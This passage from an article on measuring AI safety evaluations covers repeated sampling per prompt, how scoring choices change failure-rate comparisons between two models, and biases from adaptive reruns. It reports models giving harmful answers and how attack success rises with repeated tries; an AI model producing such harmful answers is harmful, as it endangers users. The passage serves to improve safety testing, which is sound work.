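Broadwater also compared the results with a conventional test that used three answers per prompt at temperature zero. In that test, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that the three-answer test hid a large difference between the two models.

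The number of answers can't explain most of this gap, because an average of three answers has the same expected value as an average of 100. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the conventional test gives half credit to answers that neither refuse clearly nor cause harm, while the repeated test counts them as failures. With half credit, Gemma's 100 answers per prompt would score about 0.88, still 10 points below 0.978. Random sampling gives the three-answer score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so something else probably differed, such as the grading or the state of the servers.

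More answers per prompt do lower the share of prompts with no failures. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of showing no failures in three runs and a 13% chance in 100. As expected, this share was lower in the repeated test for all four models. An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

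The comparison also depended on what counted as a failure. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding answers without a clear refusal raised the ratio to 11.4. Adding gibberish lowered it to 2.5 because 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers were incoherent, a defect that gives an attacker nothing useful.

Cost is a weak argument against this kind of test for small models. Broadwater estimates that 50 answers to each of 225 prompts cost $0.95 per model, including grading, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each. Broadwater also warns that repeats may share the state of the service. If they do, the session term applies, and the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one.

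### More repeats for borderline prompts

In the 500-prompt test, 90% of the repeats go to prompts whose verdict never changes. The most efficient plan, Neyman allocation, repeats each prompt in proportion to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). If the team already knows which 50 prompts are borderline, it can run each of those 16 times and the other 450 once. That takes 1,250 runs instead of 8,000 and gives the same sampling error of 0.18 points.

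The team must average the verdicts on each prompt first, then average those results over the 500 prompts, which gives the correct refusal rate of 95%. Pooling all 1,250 verdicts would give about 850 refusals, or 68%, because the borderline prompts are 10% of the test but 64% of the runs.

A team that doesn't know which prompts are borderline first has to identify them. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then allocating the remaining runs by the estimated standard deviations. If this initial round, or pilot, is too small, it will miss many borderline prompts. With two runs each, half of the 50 borderline prompts would give the same verdict twice and get no further repeats. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites statistical work showing that a small pilot can make this allocation less efficient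 than equal repeats.

A subtler bias appears when the same runs both select the prompts and count toward the result, as when a team reruns only failed tests, the habit described earlier. Suppose the team runs every prompt once and reruns only the answered ones, 15 more times each. About 25 borderline prompts will happen to get a refusal in the first run, and the team will record them as 100% refused because it never reruns them. The other 25 will average 47% refusals, since the extra runs dilute the first answer. Even with equal weight for every prompt, the measured refusal rate is 97.3%, and the share of harmful answers appears to be 2.7% instead of 5%.

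*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this happens in general. For example, if a clinical trial collects more data on treatments that look promising early on, the average results will understate how well the treatments work. The paper also proposes a correction.

The simplest remedy is to use the pilot only to choose the number of repeats, and to calculate the rate from new runs, with at least one for every prompt. But the extra runs can cancel out the benefit of adaptive repeats. Suppose the team runs each prompt five times in the pilot, then makes 16 new runs of each prompt that gave mixed verdicts and one of each of the others. About three borderline prompts will have looked stable in the pilot, and with one new run each they add as much noise as the other 47 borderline prompts combined. The whole test takes about 3,700 runs and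 has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, hardly better than the 0.26 points from spreading those runs equally. Adaptive repeats help most when the team can take its pilot from an earlier test of a similar pipeline.

More sophisticated methods check after each result whether more runs are needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. In an example with 200 items and ten repeats, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97%, depending on the settings, and led to equivalent overall conclusions.

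Concentrating runs on borderline prompts makes rare failures harder to find. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs of a pilot, so it would get few further runs. Pilditch's tool samples more cautiously as the measured rate approaches zero. A team without such a safeguard should set aside a fixed number of runs for its most dangerous prompts, whatever the pilot shows.
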